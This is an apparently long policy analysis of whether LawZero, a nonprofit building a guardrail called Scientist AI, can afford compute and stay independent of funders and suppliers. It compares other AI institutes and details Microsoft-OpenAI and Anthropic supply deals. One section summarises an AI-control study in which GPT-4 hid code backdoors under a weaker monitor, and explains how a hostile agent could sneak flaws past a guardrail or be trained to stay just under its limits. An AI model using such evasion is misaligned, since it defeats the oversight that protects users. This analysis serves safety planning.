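Kyutai hasn't yet been through what happened at Ai2. Its original donors are still alive and its first pledges were large, so it is too early to know what Kyutai would do if the donors lost interest. It has also rented computing power from Scaleway, a cloud company in Niel's group, so some of the donated money may have gone back to a donor's business.

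EleutherAI started in July 2020 without a rich donor. A group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing power. In February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, then among the largest language models whose weights anyone could download. It was about a ninth of the size of GPT-3 and came out nearly two years after it.

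In 2023 EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit with about two dozen staff and support from several technology companies. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had already left to start a company. By then Meta and others were publishing stronger models than EleutherAI could afford to train, and it turned to studying how models work. Its Pythia suite has 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on data in the same order, so researchers can compare how models of different sizes learn. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) still lists Pythia among the key open models for research, and Ai2 designed Olmicro to update the idea.

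EleutherAI changed its goal when the old one became more expensive. The change probably benefited the public, since others were already releasing large models and few were releasing anything like Pythia. EleutherAI could change easily because its members cared about open research in general. An institute that exists to build one particular system would find it harder to change goals.

### Mila and its many funders

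Mila, which incubated LawZero, began in 1993 as Bengio's laboratory at the Université de Montréal and grew into a nonprofit institute with more than a thousand affiliated researchers. It is funded by the federal and Québec governments, research grants, donations and companies that pay to work with it. Its professors are employed and paid by universities, mainly the Université de Montréal and McGill. If a government withdrew its support, Mila would have to cut programmes and staff, but most of its professors would keep their jobs.

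In 2025 Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director to concentrate on LawZero, and Hugo Larochelle, who had led Google's AI research in Montréal, succeeded him. Mila replaced its founder smoothly because hundreds of its researchers were already working on projects that didn't depend on him. LawZero, by contrast, has one main project, which is largely his idea.

Mila's history also gives some evidence of how the Canadian government behaves as a funder. In 2017 the government committed C$125 million to a national AI strategy, much of it for Mila and two similar institutes in Toronto and Edmonton. It didn't try to run Mila, but it put more emphasis on commercial results when it renewed the strategy in 2021 with about C$444 million over ten years. Up to C$60 million of that was for the three institutes to help turn research into products. If Canada treats LawZero the same way, it will probably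 press for products and Canadian customers when LawZero's funding comes up for renewal.

Mila's independence means nobody there can direct most of the money to one goal. Its professors choose their own topics, and Mila has never tried to train a frontier model. LawZero can't copy this structure without giving up the concentrated effort that Scientist AI needs.

### What an endowment changes

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American biology charity, funds its work from the returns on an invested endowment of roughly US$25 billion and spends around US$1 billion a year. In 2006 it opened Janelia, a research campus in Virginia whose laboratories get their core funding from HHMI and don't have to compete for outside grants. Janelia plans some of its research areas to run for about 15 years. One of its teams spent more than a decade mapping the wiring of the fruit fly's brain, work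 that would have been hard to sustain on three-year grants.

HHMI became this kind of institution only after its founder, the industrialist Howard Hughes, no longer controlled it. Hughes created it in 1953, gave it his aircraft company and made himself the sole trustee. For many years it did little research for its size, and the tax authorities suspected he was using it to avoid tax. He died in 1976 without naming a successor, and in 1984 a Delaware court appointed independent trustees. They sold the company to General Motors for about US$5 billion, which became the basis of the endowment.

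Ai2 is also funded partly by invested wealth, but that wealth belongs to the Fund for Science and Technology. This difference explains much of what happened in 2026. HHMI's trustees can decide to keep a laboratory open for 15 years, while Ai2's directors have to persuade the fund's board, which has other work to support. If the fund spends 4.5% of its US$3.1 billion each year, a typical rate for an endowment that has to last, it can give away about US$140 million. Ai2 alone spent more than that in 2024. The Allen Institute, a biology institute that Allen also founded and the fund also supports, spent US$271 million in the same year, according to Lucidodata. Both institutes have other income, but the fund clearly can't pay for everything they do. In September 2026 the fund hired its first chief investment officer (Bishop (2026), in *Tech Moves*), which suggests that its board intends it to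 last.

The same arithmetic shows why LawZero is unlikely to get an endowment soon. To spend $B$ a year at a rate $s$, an institution needs a fund of

$$E = \frac{B}{s}.$$

At a spending rate of 4.5%, an endowment would need about C$1.3 billion to match the hypothetical C$60 million a year from Canada and Germany. If the two governments instead put their C$300 million into an endowment, it would provide C$13.5 million a year, about half the annual spending LawZero planned at its launch.

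Endowments also suit biology better than AI because they can't keep up with fast-growing costs. Suppose a laboratory spends US$100 million on computing in its first year and the bill doubles every year. Its total spending after $n$ years is $100(2^n-1)$ million dollars, which reaches US$25 billion in about eight years. Investment returns would add only a little time. So even HHMI's whole endowment couldn't support a long race of that kind. It could support a laboratory that stayed out of the race, and HHMI has chosen to spend US$500 million over ten years on AI for biology.

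An endowment doesn't protect an institute from every kind of government pressure, because a charity that doesn't need government grants still needs its tax exemption. In February 2025 HHMI ended a US$60 million programme to make university science teaching more inclusive, shortly after the new American administration began attacking such programmes. HHMI gave little public explanation, so the link is not certain.

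### How much can five cases show?

The budgets below for Kyutai, EleutherAI and Mila are rough estimates.

| Institute | Annual budget | Largest funder's share | Distance from the frontier | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | US$145 million (2024) | Probably most of it, from Allen's estate and then his fund | Far behind | Purpose kept, with a turn towards smaller models and applied science |
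| Kyutai | €30 million, if the pledges last ten years | About a third of the pledges | Close in speech, far behind in general models | Kept so far |
| EleutherAI | A few million US dollars | Split among several companies and donors | Far behind | Changed from matching GPT-3 to studying how models work |
| Mila | Tens of millions of Canadian dollars | Governments together, probably more than half | Doesn't compete | Kept, with more commercial work |
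| Janelia | Part of HHMI's US$1 billion | Nearly all, from HHMI's endowment | Doesn't build general models | Kept |

The histories of these institutes suggest only that a nonprofit can do good AI research for years and survive losing a founder or donor without selling itself to investors. When money was short or costs rose, Ai2 and EleutherAI gave up scale to keep control, while OpenAI made the opposite choice in 2019.

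But these institutes may have kept control because nobody badly wanted to take it. An investor has little reason to pay billions to control a laboratory whose models are well behind those that companies give away. Microsoft could get what it wanted from Ai2 by hiring people, without changing who ran the institute. If Scientist AI works, LawZero will own something much more valuable than any of these institutes has owned, and its directors will face offers that Ai2's directors never had to consider.

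Five cases are also too few to estimate the odds well. If they were a random sample and each had the same chance $p$ of losing its nonprofit control, the chance that all five would keep it would be $(1-p)^5$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 45%. So the failure rate could be nearly one in two even though all five kept nonprofit control.

The table includes only institutes that stayed nonprofit and are still open, so the sample is far from random. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which worked on AI risk with millions of dollars from donors, closed in 2024 after its parent faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money. BigScience, the international project behind the large open model BLOOM, was designed to be temporary and left no institute to compare. The table also excludes OpenAI, which would have been listed as a success at the start of 2019, when it still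 had no investors.

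## How much computing power does Scientist AI need, and can a nonprofit afford it?

Unlike Ai2, LawZero can't easily settle for smaller models. Bengio told the Guardian in June 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks. LawZero told the Globe and Mail in February 2026 that "the vast majority" of its spending goes to computing.

The C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised can probably pay for a convincing demonstration of Scientist AI, but a system that keeps up with the best agents would cost billions of dollars a year. The more closely Scientist AI has to keep up with those agents, the harder LawZero's board will find it to refuse investors.

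### What the leading laboratories spend

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the most expensive training run will cost about US$1.1 billion in 2026 and US$6.6 billion in 2028, growing about 2.4-fold a year. It projects that the leading computing cluster will cost US$5.7 billion in 2026 and US$20.6 billion in 2028, nearly doubling each year. These projections extend past trends, and AI companies rarely publish what they spend.

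A laboratory also needs computing for experiments and for models it never releases. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about US$7 billion on computing in 2024, including about US$5 billion on research and training. Only a minority of that US$5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. If OpenAI's research computing has since grown as fast as the projected clusters, a rough extrapolation puts its cost at about US$18 billion in 2026, and the two governments' whole commitment would cover about four days of it.

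### What C$300 million would buy

Suppose LawZero spent the whole C$300 million (about US$215 million) on renting NVIDIA H100s, the chips Ai2 used for Olmo 3, at US$2.50 an hour. It would get 86 million chip-hours, enough to run about 9,800 chips for a year. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations (additions or multiplications) a second, but real training runs reach perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The total would be

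$$86\times10^{6}\ \text{hours} \times 3600\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 1.2\times10^{26}\ \text{operations.}$$

Newer chips cost more per hour but less per operation. The Datatech Times' *Alpha Compute signs $81.7m GPU lease for Missouri B300 cluster* (2026) describes a four-year lease of 592 B300 chips, which works out at US$3.94 per chip-hour. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so at that price LawZero could afford about $1.8\times10^{26}$ operations.

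But LawZero can't spend all its money on one training run. If a quarter goes to salaries and other costs, and experiments use 82% of the computing, as they can at Ai2, about US$29 million is left for the final run. That is ten times what Ai2 paid for the final run of Olmo 3, but it would buy slightly less computing than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | About $2\times10^{25}$ |
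| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | About $5\times10^{26}$ |
| LawZero, all C$300 million on one run | $1.2\times10^{26}$ |
| LawZero, after salaries and experiments | $1.7\times10^{25}$ |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the best models of 2026 probably took more computing power to train. A training run of GPT-4's size would produce a much better model today than it did in 2023 because methods have improved, but LawZero's rivals have the better methods too.

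Scientist AI also needs computing power that ordinary models don't, because LawZero has to contextualise the training data, presumably with another model. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. To read and rewrite 10 trillion tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, or 2% of the final run above. A model with 400 billion parameters would need $1.6\times10^{25}$, nearly as many as the run itself. The budget therefore depends a good deal on whether a small model can do this job well.

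Even companies outside the leading group spend more than LawZero can. Toronto-based Cohere has signed a five-year, $525.6 million contract for dedicated chips, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. If that figure is in US dollars, the contract is worth more than twice the governments' commitment to LawZero. The Government of Canada (2025) had already invested in a separate C$725 million computing project at Cohere.

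### Does a guardrail have to be as smart as the agent?

Bengio's requirement may be too strict, since checking work is often easier than doing it. In *AI Control*, a 2023 paper from the nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues told GPT-4 to hide backdoors in some of the code it wrote, then used the weaker GPT-3.5 to help catch them. Combining GPT-3.5 with a small amount of human review worked much better than simple baselines. An honest guardrail can also report a high risk when it doesn't understand an action, and the surrounding code will then block the action. If the guardrail does this, a shortage of computing power would reduce its usefulness before its safety.

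But a guardrail can give accurate probabilities and still fail to stop a cleverer agent. If one in 10,000 code changes that look like routine tidying contains a serious flaw too subtle for the guardrail to find, the guardrail will correctly put the risk of each such change at one in 10,000 and allow it. An agent that wants to do harm can submit a flawed change every time, and the guardrail will approve them all. A weak guardrail could therefore work well against accidents but badly against deliberate sabotage, which is the danger that most needs a guardrail. This makes Bengio's rule about right for hostile agents, though too strict for careless ones.

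### Could LawZero build it more cheaply?

Bengio told the Guardian that LawZero would begin with open-source models, to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. Starting from a model that somebody else has trained would save a lot of money, since the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leaders in early December.

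But it would weaken the safety case. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that licences can restrict how people use open weights, and that national security agencies may press companies to stop releasing them once the models become dangerous enough. New open-weight models could then become scarce just when good guardrails were most needed. LawZero could keep copies of older models, but they would fall further behind the agents it wanted to check.

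LawZero could also use an open-weight model only as the generator and train the estimator from scratch, since only the estimator has to be neutral. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so an estimator a tenth of the size, trained on the same data, would need a tenth of the computing power. A smaller estimator should work best in mathematics, where people can check proofs they could never have found. It would be less useful for judging whether an email will start a panic, because that takes much the same knowledge of people as writing the email. For a general guardrail, the estimator would probably still account for most of the cost.

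LawZero could also wait for training to get cheaper. Research from Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, and cheaper chips might make the saving fourfold. At that rate, a guardrail good enough for today's agents would cost a sixteenth as much to train in two years. The cost of using models has fallen faster. Epoch AI later estimated, in September 2026, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which would mainly reduce what customers pay to have their agents checked.

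By then people would be using better agents. The leading companies get the same savings and increase their spending as well. Let $a$ be the factor by which the cost of training a given ability falls each year, $g$ the factor by which the leader's spending grows, and $k$ the ratio of the leader's spending to LawZero's today. If LawZero's spending stays flat, then after $t$ years it is behind by

$$L(t) = \frac{\ln k + t\ln g}{\ln a + \ln g}\ \text{years.}$$

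If the leaders' final run costs US$1.1 billion and LawZero's costs US$29 million, $k$ is about 38. With $a=4$ and $g=2.4$, LawZero would be about 1.6 years behind in 2026 and 2.4 years behind in 2028. Even these estimates assume that LawZero could repeat its US$29 million run every year, which would take another C$300 million each time. Faster progress in training methods (a larger $a$) shortens the gap, but the gap keeps growing as long as the leaders raise their spending and LawZero doesn't.

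Bengio hopes to raise "billions more". On the same assumptions, an extra US$2 billion would allow one final training run of about US$300 million, which would put LawZero about seven months behind the leaders in 2026. These estimates assume that Scientist AI would learn as efficiently as an ordinary language model, which nobody has yet shown.

### The partnership with Hypertec and 5C

LawZero will get computing through Hypertec and 5C that Riehl describes as dedicated, but the partners don't seem to have published the number of chips, the price, the length of the contract or who will own the machines. LawZero also has not given the size or terms of NVIDIA's donation.

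Hypertec and 5C could probably supply far more computing power than LawZero can pay for. Hypertec has announced plans for up to two gigawatts of AI capacity in Europe, with nearly 100,000 chips. According to *Canadian sovereign AI*, a web page about the country's computing plans, Hypertec has also spoken of reserving up to 50,000 chips for Canada.

An earlier project gives a better idea of what LawZero might get. In September 2025, Mila (2025) announced a research hub with the same two companies at Hypertec's campus in LaSalle, Montréal, with up to three megawatts of computing capacity. A modern AI chip needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the hub could run about 1,500 to 2,000 chips. C$300 million would rent a similar number, about 1,960 H100s, for five years. The announcement doesn't mention LawZero, so the hub's machines may well go to other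 users.

Whether LawZero rents or buys its machines affects their cost as well as how much control suppliers gain. At US$3.94 an hour, renting a B300 for four years costs about US$138,000. As a guess, buying one would cost US$60,000, including its share of the server and network, and power, space and repairs would add US$30,000 over those four years. On those figures, owning is about a third cheaper. But a buyer needs most of the money at the start, and LawZero might not have it if the governments pay in yearly instalments. LawZero would also be left with old chips when better ones came out.

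Public machines could help a little. The federal government has offered up to C$890 million towards public AI computing infrastructure, according to the law firm Torys (2026). But the target date for a public supercomputer is 2031, according to the bank RBC, and LawZero would have to share the machine with other researchers. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) describes a larger federal promise, meant partly to help smaller companies that can't get enough computing. The promised 500 megawatts could run about 250,000 chips at two kilowatts each, but LawZero would still need somebody to pay for its share.

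### Could middle powers pay for it together?

Bengio proposes that countries share the cost. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone in the race* that Bengio thinks Canada is too small to have much influence alone, but says it would be a "huge mistake" for middle powers to conclude they are too late to catch up. He also co-authored the Abecassis et al. blueprint, whose lead drafter works at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

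They argue that "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills, can together build frontier models that none of them can build alone. The economics are sound because training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can share one training bill and each pay for its own use afterwards.

By their figures, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The underlying database misses most of the world's chips, so the proportions are more reliable than the totals. If those 79,000 chips had worked on one model for a year at 40% utilisation, they would have performed about $10^{27}$ operations, twice as many as training Grok 4 took. So the other G7 countries could probably have matched a leading training run of 2025 by stopping all other work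 on these chips, but they would have had little computing power left for experiments.

Abecassis and colleagues therefore rely on machines that Europe has not built yet. They expected five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that the European Commission was planning seven, for about €30 billion. That is a little over €4 billion each, less than half the US$10.8 billion that the blueprint projects for the leading cluster of 2027. Developers can train one model across several sites, but the links between sites are slower than those within a site. The gigafactories will also have other users.

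The blueprint concedes that keeping up would probably take much more investment. It cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral to show that clever methods can partly make up for having less money, but it describes their models as comparable to the frontier, not equal to it. That may be good enough for sovereignty, because a ministry can manage with a slightly weaker model that nobody abroad can switch off. It is less suitable for a guardrail that has to catch the best agents. I find the claim about clever methods plausible for models some months behind the leaders, but doubtful for the frontier itself.

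Either goal would need far more money than governments have offered LawZero. If ten countries split the cost of the leading cluster of 2028, each would pay about US$2 billion, nearly ten times what Canada and Germany have promised together. Countries paying that much would probably want to control the result. The blueprint's two precedents are CERN, the European physics laboratory, which its member states govern, and Airbus, which became a listed company with France, Germany and Spain as large shareholders. A partnership on either model might adopt LawZero's method but give LawZero's board no say over the finished system.

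## How do computing deals give partners control over an AI lab?

A cloud company or chip-maker could supply computing that neither donors nor governments will pay for, but it would want something in return. In a compute-for-equity deal, it gets shares or similar rights in exchange for computing or money to buy it. LawZero has no shares to give, but much of a supplier's influence comes from other terms, such as exclusive supply or a licence to the models, which a nonprofit can accept as easily as a company can.

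Two competition authorities have seen contracts of this kind. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their agreements and explain why they made them. The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Both authorities removed confidential details before publishing, and the FTC's staff often don't name the company they are describing.

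### Shares, votes and board seats

Microsoft invested over US$13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2024 and got few formal powers in return. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft's votes covered little more than the usual protections for investors. The agreements of 2019 and 2021 let Microsoft appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped the right. For about seven months from December 2023, Microsoft could send a non-voting observer. When OpenAI changed its legal structure in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake that Fortune (2025) valued at about US$135 billion.

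Anthropic has given its suppliers shares but kept most votes from them. Its backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. The filing describes a class of nonvoting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally elect most of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

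If votes were the only source of control, these labs would have little to fear from their suppliers.

### Investments that the lab has to spend with the investor

The FTC found that the labs had to spend a large part of the money they received from an investor on that investor's cloud services. For instance, Google had reportedly invested US$2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least US$3 billion on Google's cloud.

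This makes the shares cheaper for the supplier than they look. Suppose that it invests $I$, the lab must spend a fraction $c$ of that on its services, and it keeps a fraction $m$ of those sales after costs. The shares then really cost it

$$I(1-cm).$$

Amazon's first investment in Anthropic was US$4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend US$4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. If Amazon's margin on that spending were 40% (an invented figure), it would have earned back US$1.6 billion and paid a net US$2.4 billion for a US$4 billion stake. But this would be a saving only if Amazon couldn't have sold the same computing to somebody else, and it probably could have during the chip shortage of 2023. The supplier's risk is also limited, since one cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner couldn't pay.

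Later deals are much larger. In November 2025 Microsoft promised Anthropic up to US$5 billion and Nvidia promised up to US$10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend US$30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026 Amazon invested US$5 billion and offered up to US$20 billion more if the parties reached certain milestones. Amazon has also offered a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

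Chip-makers have tied money to purchases in a similar way. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to US$100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter wasn't binding, and in February 2026 Nvidia put US$30 billion into an ordinary funding round instead. In October 2025 AMD did the reverse, giving OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price rises. The deal gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep buying from AMD, though AMD gets no say over OpenAI.

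Purchase commitments can change how a lab behaves even if the supplier never asks for anything. In late September, Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, put Anthropic's commitments at US$518 billion. A month later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put them at roughly US$800 billion. Anthropic had about US$131 billion on hand, enough to cover a sixth of the later estimate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time. A lab in this position has to keep selling. Holding back a profitable model for safety reasons would be expensive, and if sales fell, the lab might have to ask its suppliers for easier terms.

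### Exclusive supply

Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud supplier in 2019. At first, only Microsoft could sell the technology the partnership produced, but from 2021 OpenAI could sell some of it too. In January 2023 Microsoft invested another US$10 billion, and OpenAI had to buy capacity on a series of supercomputers that Microsoft would build.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it controlled OpenAI's computing. Microsoft's conduct had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. Microsoft also had some influence over OpenAI's choice of partners. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration didn't go ahead, for a reason the published decision omits.

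In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere only what Microsoft declined to supply. This is weaker than exclusivity, but it can still discourage rival suppliers, who have to prepare an offer knowing that somebody else can take the business. The terms changed twice more, as announcements by OpenAI and Microsoft (2026) show:

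| Term | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing supply | Microsoft only | Any supplier, but OpenAI must buy another US$250 billion from Microsoft | Any supplier, with Microsoft as the primary cloud partner |
| Where OpenAI can offer its models | Microsoft's cloud only | Mostly Microsoft's cloud until AGI, for access by other companies' software | Any cloud, though new products normally go to Microsoft's first |
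| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, but excludes AGI | Exclusive until AGI; runs to 2032 and includes AGI | Not exclusive; runs to 2032 |
| Shared revenue | Each pays the other | Continues until a panel confirms AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

### Licences and the clause on AGI

A licence can let a partner keep using a lab's technology after the lab stops cooperating. In November 2023, while OpenAI's board and staff were fighting over Sam Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". These rights made Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff much more credible, because the staff could have continued working with the same technology.

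The main limit on the licence was its exclusion of AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, so it could have kept its most powerful models from Microsoft, its largest investor. This also gave OpenAI bargaining power. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

The two companies removed this protection in stages. In October 2025 they assigned an independent panel to verify AGI and extended Microsoft's access to include models that reached it. *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* (Mohamed, 2025) reported that Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until AGI was verified. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, and that Microsoft could now pursue AGI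 without OpenAI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue whatever its technology could do. Willison (2026) reads this as the end of the AGI clause, two months after both companies said its definition and process were unchanged.

### What suppliers learn, and what it costs to leave

A supplier that runs a lab's machines can learn a lot about the lab, and more if the contract requires reports. The FTC found that one cloud company saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. One partnership was described in a document as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. At least one partnership let staff work inside the other company, and one company called such staff the main way of passing on technical knowledge. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. All three cloud companies also build models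 that may compete with their partners'.

Leaving a computing partner takes time as well as money. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Software written for one company's chips may not run on another's. Nvidia's CUDA, for example, works only with Nvidia chips. Nvidia's donation could therefore tie LawZero to Nvidia's technology without giving the company any rights.

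The FTC also mentions the fees cloud companies charge for taking data out. These fees are probably unimportant for a lab that works with text. Ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes, and moving them at US$0.09 a gigabyte would cost about US$3,600. Rewriting and testing the software would cost far more.

### Do these deals amount to control?

British merger law distinguishes between material influence over a company's policy, the practical ability to determine that policy, and legal control. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft could now determine OpenAI's commercial policy.

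The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft could not control OpenAI, though its influence was strong. OpenAI had found other investors, made a deal with Apple and launched products that competed with Microsoft's. The CMA also examined Altman's return as chief executive in 2023. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of his dismissal and little direct contact with the board afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the revolt against his dismissal.

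In reaching its decision, the CMA gave particular weight to the changes of January 2025, which had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. It's unclear what the CMA would have decided a year earlier. Critics suspected political pressure to put economic growth first, and TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes a campaigner who accused the government of defanging the regulator. That suspicion is hard to test, but the CMA's published reasoning can explain the decision without political pressure.

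Anthropic's deals raised less concern in Britain. In September 2024 the CMA found that it couldn't review Amazon's partnership because Anthropic's British business was too small. Two months later it decided that Google hadn't gained even material influence over Anthropic.

The FTC's staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for labs to change suppliers, leave other developers short of computing and give suppliers sensitive information. They didn't decide whether any deal was illegal or gave a supplier control. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the contract terms but objected to the warnings as speculation from a quick study of three deals. He is right that three deals can't show what usually happens, but their terms are good evidence of what a supplier can ask for and what a lab under pressure will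 accept.

A finding of "no control" is also less reassuring to a safety organisation than to a competition authority. Microsoft helped to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023 even though it could not determine OpenAI's policy.

### Which channels stay open at a nonprofit?

A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but it can still give a supplier the right to fill a board seat, as OpenAI's nonprofit once did for Microsoft. A Canadian nonprofit could also make a supplier a voting member. It could agree to a price that depends on the nonprofit's sales, as long as the price is reasonable for the service.

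| Source of influence | At a nonprofit | Terms that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Closed, unless it sells part of a subsidiary | Full ownership of any subsidiary |
| Board seats and votes | Open | No director, observer or member chosen by a supplier |
| Exclusive supply or first refusal | Open | Freedom to buy elsewhere at any time |
| Spending commitments and credits | Open | Short contracts and the right to resell unused capacity |
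| Revenue share | Open | A fixed price in cash |
| Licence to the models | Open | No licence, even if the lab closes or misses a payment |
| Confidential information | Open | Encrypted weights and no supplier staff in research teams |
| Cost of switching | Open | Portable software and long notice from the supplier |

A lab that cannot offer shares could face worse terms in the rest of the deal, because a supplier that wants more than cash for a discount may ask for exclusivity or a licence instead. But a supplier without shares gains nothing when the lab becomes more valuable, so it has less reason to push for fast growth.

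A licence to the weights would be the most dangerous of these terms for LawZero. The supplier could remove the safeguards, and the board could object only if the licence forbade their removal. Access to the guardrail's answers would be risky too. A supplier that builds agents could test millions of actions to learn which ones the guardrail allows, then train its agents to stay just inside the limit. The contract should forbid the supplier from training on anything it sees.

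Encryption helps enforce such a promise. LawZero could hold the keys to its stored weights, so a copied disk would be useless. The chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, but some recent chips can shield a running model from the staff who operate the machines. This protection depends on the chip-maker's design, and it doesn't stop a supplier from switching the machines off.

Using several suppliers is the best protection against control by any one of them. Anthropic, a large lab, has signed agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX, according to an announcement on the website of GIC, a Singaporean fund that invests in it. Its models run on three kinds of chip. A small lab would find this harder. If LawZero split 2,000 chips among three suppliers, no one supplier's share would be enough for its largest training runs, and it might lose volume discounts. It could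 instead train in one place, keep copies of its weights and data in another, and regularly test that its software runs there.

A supplier should have to give more notice than the lab before ending a computing deal. Anthropic pays SpaceX US$1.25 billion a month under a contract that lasts until May 2029 and that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026). InterCapital puts the contract's full value at up to US$45 billion, but Anthropic could end it after paying about US$3.75 billion for the notice period. SpaceX, which also develops AI, could end it too, and Anthropic would then have three months to replace the computing. If LawZero needed two months to finish a training run and six to move to another supplier, it should ask for at least eight months' notice. It should also limit the supplier's reasons for ending the contract, so that the supplier could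 not end it because of a disagreement over something LawZero published.

A lab can also pay for chips without giving up shares. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise about US$36 billion of debt, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. A nonprofit could lease chips in the same way, but lenders would want reliable income. LawZero would probably need a firm multi-year funding commitment from its governments, which would make it depend more on ministers and less on a cloud company.

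### Could a lab renegotiate later?

Suppliers have often been passive. Microsoft never appointed the director it was entitled to, and it let OpenAI compete with it for customers. When the terms became too tight, OpenAI got out of most of them within about 15 months. This history is a fair reason not to treat every restrictive clause as a takeover, and a lab that refused all such clauses might get no computing.

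But OpenAI made concessions to gain this freedom. In October 2025 it committed another US$250 billion to Microsoft's cloud. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains that in April 2026 it also gave up its share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's products in exchange for an end to exclusivity. Over the same negotiations, OpenAI lost the term most closely related to its mission, a clause that would have kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence.

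OpenAI also had a strong alternative to Microsoft. Before the April settlement, Amazon had said that it planned to invest US$50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action. Microsoft had good reason to compromise because its rivals badly wanted OpenAI as a customer.

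LawZero couldn't expect the same treatment. The whole Canadian and German commitment is worth less than a thousandth of OpenAI's US$250 billion order, so a large cloud company would lose little by refusing to renegotiate. A supplier also has little reason to seek control of such a small customer now, while Scientist AI is unproven. LawZero is therefore more likely to get protective terms in its first contracts than after its software, data and training runs depend on one company's machines.

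## Can a nonprofit hire and keep the researchers it needs?

LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and wants well over 200. It can probably reach 100 by hiring people who would otherwise work at universities or small companies. It can't outbid a leading AI company for a researcher the company badly wants, because such companies pay largely in shares, which a nonprofit can't offer.

### Why companies can pay so much more

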